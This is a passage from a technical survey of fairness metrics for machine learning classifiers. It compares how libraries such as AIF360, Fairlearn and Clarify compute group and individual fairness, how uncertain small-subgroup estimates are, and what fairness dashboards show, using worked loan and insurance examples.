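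Some tools go further and combine different metrics, as the research prototype FairAware does in its weighted overall score.

### Two versions of the odds gap

Equalized odds involves two rates, so a tool that reports it as one number has to combine a gap in true positive rates with a gap in false positive rates. Libraries do this in different ways. Suppose a new model produces these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
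|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | −0.20 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | +0.20 |

AIF360's average odds difference is the average of the two signed gaps. With A as the privileged group, that is (−0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps in absolute value, which is 0.20.

In this example, the lender refuses good payers twice as often in group B as in group A, and lends to defaulters twice as often too. Yet AIF360's documentation states that a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds". Equal odds always give 0, but unequal odds can too, so the statement is wrong as a general rule. A user made a similar complaint on AIF360's GitHub page in April 2024, in an issue whose title calls the metric "wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation".

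The signed average is useful for measuring whether the model leans towards approving one group. If the lender set a stricter threshold for group B, both of B's rates would fall and the average would be negative. But if the model is worse at telling good payers from defaulters in group B, B's true positive rate falls while its false positive rate rises, and the two changes partly or wholly cancel. A lender that relied on the average could therefore miss the kind of failure that equalized odds is meant to detect.

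AIF360 has a separate metric, average odds error, which averages the absolute values of the gaps and gives 0.20 here. Fairlearn now offers this kind of average as an option. In a GitHub discussion about that option, one participant was "very surprised" that AIF360 let the differences cancel. Even without cancellation, the average can be much smaller than the larger gap. For gaps of 0.30 and 0.02, the average is 0.16, while Fairlearn would report 0.30 by default.

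Other libraries also disagree. The *Equalized odds* function in the R package yardstick takes the largest gap, as Fairlearn does. The Python library Holistic AI uses the signed average, and its documentation describes results between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, so the model in the table would pass comfortably.

### Subgroups

A model can treat women and young people well on average and still treat young women badly. Checking for this requires combining attributes, which quickly increases the number of groups. Ferrara and colleagues divide the Adult census data by five races, four age bands and two sexes, which makes 40 groups, or 89 counting broader groups such as all women or all Black men. Ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 groups, not counting the broader ones.

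In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) present a Python toolkit for comparing such subgroups. They tested it on a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will have surgery within six months of diagnosis, using the health records of 3,880 people in All of Us, a US research programme. The gaps between groups were much larger when they combined race and gender than when they considered each separately.

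| Largest gap between groups | Race alone | Gender alone | Race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The 33-point gap in true positive rates is between white women (78%) and white men (45%). An analysis by race alone combines the two groups and gives a single rate of 61% for white patients.

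Part of the increase is arithmetic. A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting a group always produces at least one subgroup with a rate at least as high as the original and one with a rate at least as low. If the analyst keeps every subgroup, the largest gap therefore cannot shrink. It will usually grow even if the model works equally well for everyone, because rates from smaller samples vary more by chance.

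Souligne and Subbian tested whether the gaps in error rates could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels 200 times. After each shuffle they recalculated the gaps, adjusted for the patients' other characteristics, to see what a model with no connection to race or gender would produce. The real gaps were no larger than chance could explain. However, Souligne and Subbian warn that the test can give this result whenever race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does. The test therefore can't show whether the model serves white men worse.

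### How uncertain a rate is

In the loan example, group B's true positive rate is 80%, but only 20 people in the group would repay. If those 20 are a random sample of the good payers the lender might meet, the standard error of the rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.089.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 18 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. Group A, with 50 good payers, has a margin of 11 points. A tool would report the gap between the two groups as zero, but that gap has a margin of about 21 points, so the lender's perfect score on equal opportunity is compatible with a serious gap in either direction.

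Reducing group B's margin to five points would take about 246 good payers, or about 1,230 applicants from that group at a base rate of 20%. Selection rates are easier to estimate because they use data from every applicant, not just good payers. The lender's 18-point selection gap has a margin of 13 points, so the gap is distinguishable from zero, but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

For very small groups, the usual formula can give a margin of error that is far too narrow. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset and compared several ways of calculating intervals for the gap in selection rates between a group and everyone else. The table shows the usual interval beside a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that all combinations of rates are equally likely (a flat prior) and updates that assumption with the data.

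| Group in the test data | People | Usual 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The usual method gives its narrowest interval for the group of two, because the formula assigns no uncertainty to a group's rate when everyone sampled from it gets the same prediction. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the same data, has the same problem, since resampling two identical predictions always gives the same result. The Bayesian interval better reflects how little two people can reveal, but at that size it depends heavily on the prior. When Ferrara and colleagues used a prior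 based on the training data, one version of the interval for the group of two narrowed to between −0.240 and 0.014.

One proposed test computes an interval for the gap between groups. It uses the usual formula only when at least 30 people have each prediction both inside and outside the group, and the Bayesian method otherwise. It reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. The test was compared with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 0.1, using 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while the new test consistently found too little evidence. For one large group in the Adult data, the fixed rule missed a gap that was smaller than 0.1 but too consistent to be due to chance.

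Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of the population, it would have to refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the test detected a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% of the population, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member.

A significance test doesn't show by itself whether a model is fair, because the result depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the gap. A trivial gap can be statistically significant in a very large group, while a harmful gap may not be in a small one. In the latter case, a report of "no significant violation" could easily mislead someone into thinking the model had passed.

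Another way to handle small groups is to give them less weight. Ferrara and colleagues describe a measure by Michael Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-percentage-point gap that affects 1% of people scores 0.005, while a two-point gap that affects half of them scores 0.01. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that some metrics "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups in this way. Uncertainty about how a small group is treated doesn't make bad treatment more acceptable.

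### How many groups create false gaps

The Berkeley researchers had to allow for the number of departments they examined, and analysts who test many subgroups face the same problem. If a model treats 40 groups identically and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, two will look unfair on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Fairlearn's guide recommends statistical corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 40 groups is tested at the 0.125% level. This controls false alarms but makes real unfairness in small groups even harder to detect.

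Reporting only the largest gap can still exaggerate the differences between groups, because it compares the highest and lowest rates among all of them. Suppose ten groups each contain 20 good payers, and the lender's true approval rate for good payers is 80% in every group. By chance, some groups will have observed rates above 80% and others below. The expected gap between the highest and lowest observed rates is roughly 27 points, although the true gap is zero.

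Lum and colleagues show that this upward bias affects every summary they examined, including averages and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, with known true rates, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The summaries exaggerated the gaps more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages. Developers might then sacrifice accuracy to fix a gap that doesn't exist.

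For the variance, the size of the bias is known exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

An analyst can estimate the sampling variance, which is the square of each group's standard error, and subtract it from the observed variance. In the example with ten groups, the sampling variance is about 0.008. Someone who skipped the subtraction would conclude that the groups' true rates typically differ from their average by about nine percentage points, when they are all equal.

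A confidence interval for the corrected variance requires a second correction. Each bootstrap sample adds random variation to data that already contain some, so Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts. They tested the method on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Share of intervals that contained the true variance | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
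|---|---|---|---|
| True rates equal, groups of equal size | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True rates equal, groups of unequal size | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| True rates unequal, groups of equal size | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| True rates unequal, groups of unequal size | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap intervals never contained the true value. Adding such intervals to a dashboard would make a false gap look well supported.

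The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across race and age. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities, but the corrected ones included it. The oldest of their eight age bands held only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people. Many analysts drop such small groups, as Souligne and Subbian did with groups of fewer than 20. Lum and colleagues point out that this can further marginalise people already underrepresented in the data. Their correction lets analysts keep small groups, but it applies only to the variance, not to the largest gap, which Fairlearn reports by default.

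### When a gap justifies action

Even with a good estimate of the uncertainty, someone has to decide what to do about a gap. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule that gives one of four recommendations: fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing. The recommendation depends on the size of the gap, the estimated probability that the true gap exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people with positive labels in the smaller group. For a large gap, the recommendation is to fix the model if the gap is well supported and to collect more data if it is based on few people.

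They compared this rule with simpler ones in simulations where they knew whether a gap deserved action. The average penalty counts missed bias more heavily than false alarms (unnecessary fixes).

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap only | 37.38% | 16.05% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval only | 22.70% | 44.83% | 1.624 |
| Practical size threshold only | 29.36% | 30.08% | 1.395 |
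| Fan and Wang's combined rule | 3.68% | 4.79% | 0.966 |

Using only the confidence interval had the highest cost of these rules because it missed almost half of the real problems. This is a reason not to replace a crude gap threshold with an equally crude significance test. The combined rule made far fewer errors of both kinds than the gap alone, but it reduced the average cost by only 19%. The cost reduction is probably the better measure of its benefit, since a rule that allows for collecting more data avoids some errors by postponing the decision.

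Fan and Wang also applied the rule to 38 audits of standard fairness datasets. Based on the gap alone, 32 of the models needed fixing. Under the combined rule, the advice was to fix only eight of those 32, collect more data for 20 and monitor four. The datasets don't record which gaps deserved action, so the audits show how much the advice changes but not whether it improves.

The rule did worst in the simulation where real bias was rare. There, the version that Fan and Wang had calibrated for general use produced 54.5% more loss than the best rule for those conditions, because it delayed action too long while evidence accumulated. Acting on the gap alone produced even more loss. For rare but serious harms, they suggest pooling data from other sources, sampling more people from the affected group, or acting as a precaution before the evidence is conclusive.

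## Instance-level metrics and their conflict with group metrics

Splitting a population into smaller and smaller subgroups eventually leaves single people, for whom selection rates and error rates mean nothing. Most instance-level metrics instead compare a person with other people or with a hypothetical version of themselves, so someone has to decide which comparisons make sense. That decision is the main difficulty with these metrics and explains much of their conflict with group metrics.

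### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, they require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, close to 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the decision and close to 1 if they are very different. M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to each possible outcome for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most ten percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes.

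An ordinary threshold can break the rule. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.80. Applicants with scores of 0.79 and 0.81 are only 0.02 apart, but the first is always refused and the second always gets a loan. To comply, the lender would have to approve applicants by lottery, with the chance of approval rising gradually across the whole range of scores. The threshold would be allowed under a different distance measure that placed 0.79 and 0.81 far apart.

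A lender can always satisfy the rule by giving everybody the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the compliant classifier with the lowest expected loss for the lender, which linear programming can find efficiently. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object that the rule ignores what people deserve. If a lender reversed every decision of a compliant classifier, the differences between people's outcomes would stay the same size, so the new classifier would comply too.

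Choosing the distance is the harder problem, and Dwork and colleagues count it among the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows that even a simple case can be difficult. In its example, a job applicant has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and someone must decide whether that applicant is closer to a person with a master's degree and the same experience or to a third candidate, and by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs. This is much less work than scoring every pair, but no sample can guarantee that the rule holds for all of them.

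### Consistency

Without an agreed distance, a tool can measure distance between the features in the data. The consistency score, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Fair Representations*, finds each person's k nearest neighbours and compares their decisions:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

The outer sum covers all n people, and the inner sum covers the k neighbours of person i. Since every decision is 0 or 1, the result is the average share of a person's neighbours who got the same decision as that person. AIF360 uses five neighbours by default. The example below uses two and compares six applicants by income alone.

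| Applicant | Income | Decision | Decisions for the two nearest neighbours | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | Refused | Refused, approved | 0.5 |
| 2 | $22,000 | Refused | Refused, approved | 0.5 |
| 3 | $25,000 | Approved | Refused, refused | 0 |
| 4 | $40,000 | Approved | Approved, approved | 1 |
| 5 | $42,000 | Approved | Approved, approved | 1 |
| 6 | $45,000 | Approved | Approved, approved | 1 |

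The shares add up to 4, so consistency is 4/6, or about 0.67. Applicant 3 causes the whole shortfall, but the score can't show whether the lender was wrong to approve applicant 3 or wrong to refuse applicants 1 and 2.

The result also depends on how the analyst prepares the features. If the data contain income in dollars and age in years, a $100 difference in income counts for more than a 50-year difference in age unless the analyst rescales them. A more serious weakness is that nearly all of a person's nearest neighbours in the data may come from that person's own group, because the groups live in different places or earn different amounts. A lender that approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B could then score close to 1.

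An older page of AIF360's documentation misstates the formula, dividing by k outside the absolute value bars instead of inside them. With five neighbours, that version gives 0.2 when the lender approves everybody, although the correct answer is 1.

### Three tests called "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Fairness tools and papers use the word for at least three tests, and a model can pass one while failing another.

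The simplest test is to change each person's entry in the protected-attribute column, run the model again and count how many predictions change. If seven of a lender's 200 decisions changed, the flip rate would be 3.5%. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a metric of this kind, the Unfairness Score.

A high flip rate is good evidence that the model uses the protected attribute directly. But if the model is not given the attribute, the flip rate is always zero, because the model computes Ŷ = f(X), where X is everything except the protected attribute A, and changing A cannot change Ŷ. If the lender deletes the column and then refuses everyone from a district where most of group B lives, the flip rate is zero even though the lender refuses most of the group.

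Changing one column can also produce records of people who could not exist. If an analyst changes "male" to "female" in a census record, the record may still list that person as a husband. A model may behave unpredictably on such records because its training data contained none like them.

**Matching people across groups.** *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids this problem by pairing each member of one group with a similar counterpart from the other. It chooses the pairs by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between counterparts. For large datasets, it approximates this with a neural network that generates a counterpart for each person. The analyst then looks for people who received a different decision from their counterpart, a set called the flipset.

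Suppose an analyst pairs each of the 100 people in group B of the loan example with one of the 100 in group A. The lender approved 50 people in A and 32 in B, so under any pairing, the people in B who did worse than their counterparts outnumber those who did better by 18. That difference is just the demographic parity gap. The new information is how many people did worse and how many did better. It could be that 18 did worse and nobody did better, or that 50 did worse and 32 did better. In the second case, 82 of the 100 people in B got a different decision from their counterparts, which could point to unfair treatment of particular subgroups.

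Black and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial hiring data that record only hair length and work experience. The women who did better than their male counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women who did worse. But the women who did worse also had much less experience than their counterparts, which turned out to be the reason for the model's decisions. An expert would still have to judge whether the job required that experience. Black and colleagues treat the flipset as a starting point for an investigation, not as proof of discrimination.

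Clarify's version, which AWS describes in *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, uses each person's nearest neighbours in the favoured group instead of a single counterpart. It reports

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n,

where F⁺ is the number of refused people whose neighbours got approval, F⁻ is the number of approved people whose neighbours got a refusal, and n is the size of the disfavoured group. If both counts are 20 in a group of 100, the result is zero, even though 40 people got a different decision from similar people in the other group. Showing F⁺ and F⁻ separately would preserve that information.

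**Tracing causes.** Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask what the model would have predicted if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed as well. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. U stands for background factors that nobody observed, and the subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets the person's group to a′. To compute this, the analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others. There are three steps. The analyst estimates the person's background factors from the data, changes the group, and then uses the equations to recalculate everything the group affects, including the prediction.

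Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose X = A + U, where X is a driver's preference for red, A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is the driver's aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. If this driver had been of another race, X would have been 2.

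| Insurer's pricing rule | Price now | Price after changing only the race column | Price after tracing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price = X (never reads race) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price = X − A (reads race) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The two tests give opposite results for both rules. The first rule passes the column test even though it charges the driver more for a preference that has nothing to do with accidents. The second rule uses race only to remove that extra charge, so it charges every driver for aggressiveness alone, yet it fails the column test. A designer who labels the column test "counterfactual fairness" could therefore lead users to reject the fairer rule. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* could cause this confusion, because it defines counterfactual fairness as changing the attribute while keeping all others the same.

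The causal test's weakness is that it needs a causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, so even a good experiment can't fully confirm the chosen one. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone has to choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Black and colleagues note that a practice can break US or UK discrimination law even if the protected attribute did not cause the disparity, so a causal test could also miss illegal discrimination.

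Kusner and colleagues applied their method to a survey of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected students' earlier grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades, so none of the recorded features was safe to use. Instead, they assumed that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, influenced all three, and used their estimate of it to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. But if first-year grades are themselves biased, as they assumed, some of the lost accuracy comes from not reproducing that bias.

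Counterfactual fairness is also closer to a group criterion than it looks. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity. Intuitively, a fair prediction depends only on a person's background factors, so if those have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too. Rosenblatt also argues that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair, and concludes that the two are basically equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. Equal rates alone clearly don't guarantee counterfactual fairness, since half the people in a group could gain from their membership while the other half lose by it.

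"Counterfactual" has yet another meaning in PAIR's *What-If Tool*, a Google dashboard for exploring models, where it refers to the most similar data point with a different classification, whichever group it belongs to. This can help a user understand a decision, but it doesn't compare groups.

### Inequality between people

Speicher and colleagues take a different approach that needs no measure of similarity. They treat each decision as giving a person some benefit and use formulas from economics to measure how unequally a model distributes it. Their benefit is

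b = ŷ − y + 1,

which is 2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a false negative. A loan applicant therefore gets 2 for an undeserved approval and 0 for an undeserved refusal. If μ is the average benefit, the generalized entropy index is

GE(α) = 1 / (nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1].

Clarify sets α to 2. In group A of the loan example, 10 people get 2, 10 get 0 and 80 get 1, so μ is 1. The sum is 10 × 3 + 10 × (−1) + 80 × 0 = 20, and dividing it by 2 × 100 gives 0.1.

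The formula is undefined when α is 1, but as α approaches 1, its value approaches the Theil index, (1/n) Σ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ), where people with no benefit contribute zero to the sum. A smaller α makes the index more sensitive to low benefits. The table compares the two indices for the original decisions and two crude policies.

| Decisions | Accuracy | Average benefit | GE with α = 2 | Theil index |
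|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, original | 80% | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.139 |
| Group B, original | 80% | 1.12 | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Group B, approve everyone | 20% | 1.80 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Group B, refuse everyone | 80% | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.223 |

Approving everyone in group B gives the lowest inequality, although 80 of the 100 would default. If every prediction is a false positive, everyone gets a benefit of 2 and the index is zero, as AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* notes. A lender with perfect predictions would also score zero. Speicher and colleagues show that the classifier with the lowest index can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best available one, so a tool should never show this index without accuracy beside it. They also say the benefit values should depend on the context. For example, a loan that ends with the borrower losing a home should not count as twice the benefit of a correct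 decision.

AWS gives the range of the index as 0 to 0.5, but it can go higher. Refusing everyone in group A gives exactly 0.5, and it would give 2 if 80 of those 100 people would have repaid. Speicher and colleagues report a value near 0.6 on the COMPAS data.

The index is an instance-level metric in a limited sense, because it depends only on how many people receive each benefit, not on who they are. So, like the group metrics, it can't detect an unfair swap between two applicants who would both repay, though the similarity rule could.

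Unlike consistency, the index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For all 200 applicants it is 0.087, of which only 0.002 lies between groups A and B. Group differences can still matter when the between-group part is this small. Every error by an imperfect model adds to inequality between individuals, while the between-group part reflects only the groups' average benefits, and extra bad loans can raise a group's average. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing people into finer groups never lowers the between-group part.

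### Equal selection against similar treatment

To equalise selection rates in the loan example without refusing more people in group A, the lender would have to approve 18 more people in group B. Suppose it originally approved everyone with a score of at least 0.80, and the next 18 people in group B scored between 0.70 and 0.80. If it lowers the threshold to 0.70 for group B only, an applicant from B with a score of 0.75 gets a loan, while a nearly identical applicant from A with a higher score of 0.76 is refused. Lowering the threshold for both groups would get both applicants approved, but it would also approve more people from group A overall, so the gap would probably remain.

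Dwork and colleagues calculate how much selection rates can differ between groups when similar people are treated similarly. Suppose a regulator sorts applications into strong and weak ones, treats applications of the same type as identical, and sets the distance between the types at 0.6. In group A, 50% of applications are strong, and in group B, 20% are. Making B's mix match A's would mean moving 30% of B's applications a distance of 0.6, which gives an "earthmover distance" of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no two people are more than 1 apart, this distance equals the largest gap in selection rates that the similarity rule allows. A lender that approved 80% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones would reach this limit, with a gap of 18 percentage points, while still following the rule. The rule guarantees roughly equal selection rates only when the groups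 are already similar.

Enforcing both equal selection and similar treatment can make a classifier useless. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and whose members almost all have low credit scores. An equal number of people in the majority also have low scores. A lender wants to advertise a good loan to people with high scores and a worse one to everyone else. Equal selection requires the lender to show the good offer to the minority as often as to the majority, and similar treatment requires showing it to the majority's low scorers as often as to the minority. The lender ends up showing everyone the good offer with about the same probability, whatever their score.

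Without equal selection, a hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting advertisement. About half of the people who see that offer belong to the minority, so the lender could drive away nearly the whole minority while keeping most of its majority customers. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest requiring both equal selection across groups and similar treatment within each group, while relaxing similar treatment between groups. Separate thresholds are similar in that they never put a lower-scoring applicant ahead of a higher-scoring one from the same group. Rosenblatt also recommends preserving the order within each group.

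Speicher and colleagues found a related conflict in the COMPAS data. They trained a series of models with increasingly strict limits on the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As inequality between the groups fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. For some of the limits, total inequality was higher than in the model with no limit, which an analyst who looked only at the group gap would have missed.

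### Binns's reply

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that clashes between instance-level and group metrics come from different assumptions about why groups differ, not from a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Each assumption has a matching instance-level metric and group metric.

| Assumed cause of the gap | Instance-level choice | Group choice |
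|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's recorded features as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust conditions | Adjust the features for group disadvantage first | Demographic parity |

In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that women have a worse repayment record than men. Its investigation suggests that clerks were more lenient with men who paid late, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can equalise approval rates or adjust women's records before deciding which applicants are similar. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. If the bank finds no such causes, it can compare the unadjusted records or require equal calibration, and that complaint is unlikely.

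The same reasoning applies to the two applicants with scores of 0.75 and 0.76. If the lender believes unfair conditions lowered everyone's score in group B by 0.10, the applicant from B should have a score of 0.85. The lender then follows the similarity rule by approving that person first. Dwork and colleagues had already allowed for such adjustments, citing colleges that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

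Binns also questions whether "individual" fairness is about individuals. A model gives the same decision to everyone with the same recorded features, so it generalises from a group, though a very small one. Someone who believes that every applicant deserves to be judged on their own circumstances has reason to object to both kinds of metric, and perhaps to using a model at all.

The argument is persuasive about principles, but it leaves two practical problems. First, someone still has to estimate how much of a gap is unjust. If the lender thinks unfair conditions account for half of group B's disadvantage, it can adjust the scores by less, but neither demographic parity nor equal calibration reflects that view. Second, the two kinds of metric detect different failures even when people agree about the cause of the gap. For example, picking borrowers at random from group B can satisfy demographic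 parity while passing over many strong applicants.

The metrics also conflict under fairness tools' default settings. Consistency and Clarify's flip test compare people using the features as recorded, which assumes that those features describe people fairly. Demographic parity makes most sense to someone who doubts that assumption. A dashboard that shows these metrics side by side may therefore present a disagreement about the causes of a gap as a technical trade-off, unless users can adjust the features before the software searches for neighbours.

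## What existing tools display

Half of the eight tools in the table below compute no instance-level score, so their users never see group and instance-level metrics disagree.

AIF360, Fairlearn and Clarify are for people who write code. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit toolkit for policymakers as well as data scientists. The What-If Tool needs little or no code. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) first had journalists and activists in mind, but report in *The What-If Tool* that the tool ended up suiting people with some machine learning experience.

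The other three are research prototypes. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface for finding subgroups for which a model performs poorly. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) deals with decisions that rank people. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairHIL, a prototype designed with loan officers and data scientists at an Italian bank.

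### Tools and metrics

In this table, "yes" means a tool's paper or documentation describes a way to compute the measure, and "no" means it doesn't. "Performance" covers overall measures of prediction quality, such as accuracy.

| Tool | Performance | Selection rates | Error-rate gaps | Precision gaps | Calibration | Instance-level scores | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
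| Fairlearn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Clarify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Aequitas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| What-If Tool | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| FairVis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FairSight | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| FairHIL | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of AIF360's group metrics compare two groups at a time, and only one of Clarify's metrics compares groups within the categories of a second attribute. The What-If Tool shows a confusion matrix for each group, from which users can calculate selection and error rates themselves. For a given person, it also finds the most similar person who got the other outcome, but it doesn't turn that comparison into a score. Fairlearn's guide covers only demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, but Fairlearn's MetricFrame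 feature can calculate other metrics, such as precision, for each group.

Google's Fairness Indicators, a library for TensorFlow models, resembles the code libraries in the table. It reports confusion-matrix rates for the data slices the user defines.

Seven of the eight tools display selection rates, and seven display error rates. Fewer display precision gaps. None displays calibration, although *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) lists it among the six most commonly used fairness metrics.

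FairVis offers ten metrics, including accuracy, recall, precision and both error rates, but not the selection rate. For the lender in the loan example, five of the ten would be equal across groups and five would differ, but none would show that the lender approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Users could add the selection rate, since FairVis accepts new formulas, but they would first have to notice that it was missing.

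### From the library to the screen

The AIF360 library had 71 metrics at its launch in 2018, but its web demonstration showed only five. In early mock-ups, users picked a dataset, one or two protected attributes, and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that these choices overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, who did not yet have a basis for making them. The final version asked users only to pick one of three datasets. It then charted all five metrics for two protected attributes and marked the values that count as fair with a coloured band.

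The band makes a chart easier to read, but it also sets the tolerable gap before the user has thought about it. Aequitas also colours its reports, with green bars for groups within the tolerated range and red bars for groups that fare worse than the reference group. In Clarify's documentation, AWS pairs metrics with plain questions to help users understand them. For the gap in selection rates, it asks whether an imbalance in positive predictions might indicate bias.

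Fairlearn's summary functions show the least, because each returns a single number. The example data in Fairlearn's guide contain 18 people in three groups, and the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. The true positive rates are fairly close, between 40% and 60%. The 1.0 comes from the false positive rates, which are 0% in a group with one negatively labeled person and 100% in a group with two. The data are only there to demonstrate the code, but a user could not tell from the output that the groups were so small.

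FairHIL lets data scientists choose among five metrics but shows loan officers only the difference in selection rates, a metric that Nakao and colleagues considered simple and widely used. The next table lists what several displays would show for the same lender, with group A as the reference group.

| Display | Result for the loan example |
|---|---|
| FairHIL for loan officers | Difference in selection rates: −0.18 |
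| FairHIL for data scientists, all five metrics | Difference in selection rates: −0.18; ratio of selection rates: 0.64; equal opportunity difference: 0; average odds difference: 0; Theil index: 0.11 |
| Fairlearn's equalized odds difference | 0 |
| Aequitas, with ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 allowed | Four of six ratios outside the range |
| What-If Tool | Accuracy: 80% and 80%; false positives: 10% and 16%; false negatives: 10% and 4% |

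The last row doesn't match the lender's error rates, which are 20% in both groups, because the What-If Tool, as Wexler and colleagues present it, divides the number of errors by everyone in the group. Group B has 16 false positives among 100 applicants, so the tool would show 16%, whereas the false positive rate divides those 16 by the 80 applicants who would default. A lender with equal error rates would therefore appear to make errors at different rates in each group, only because the base rates differ.

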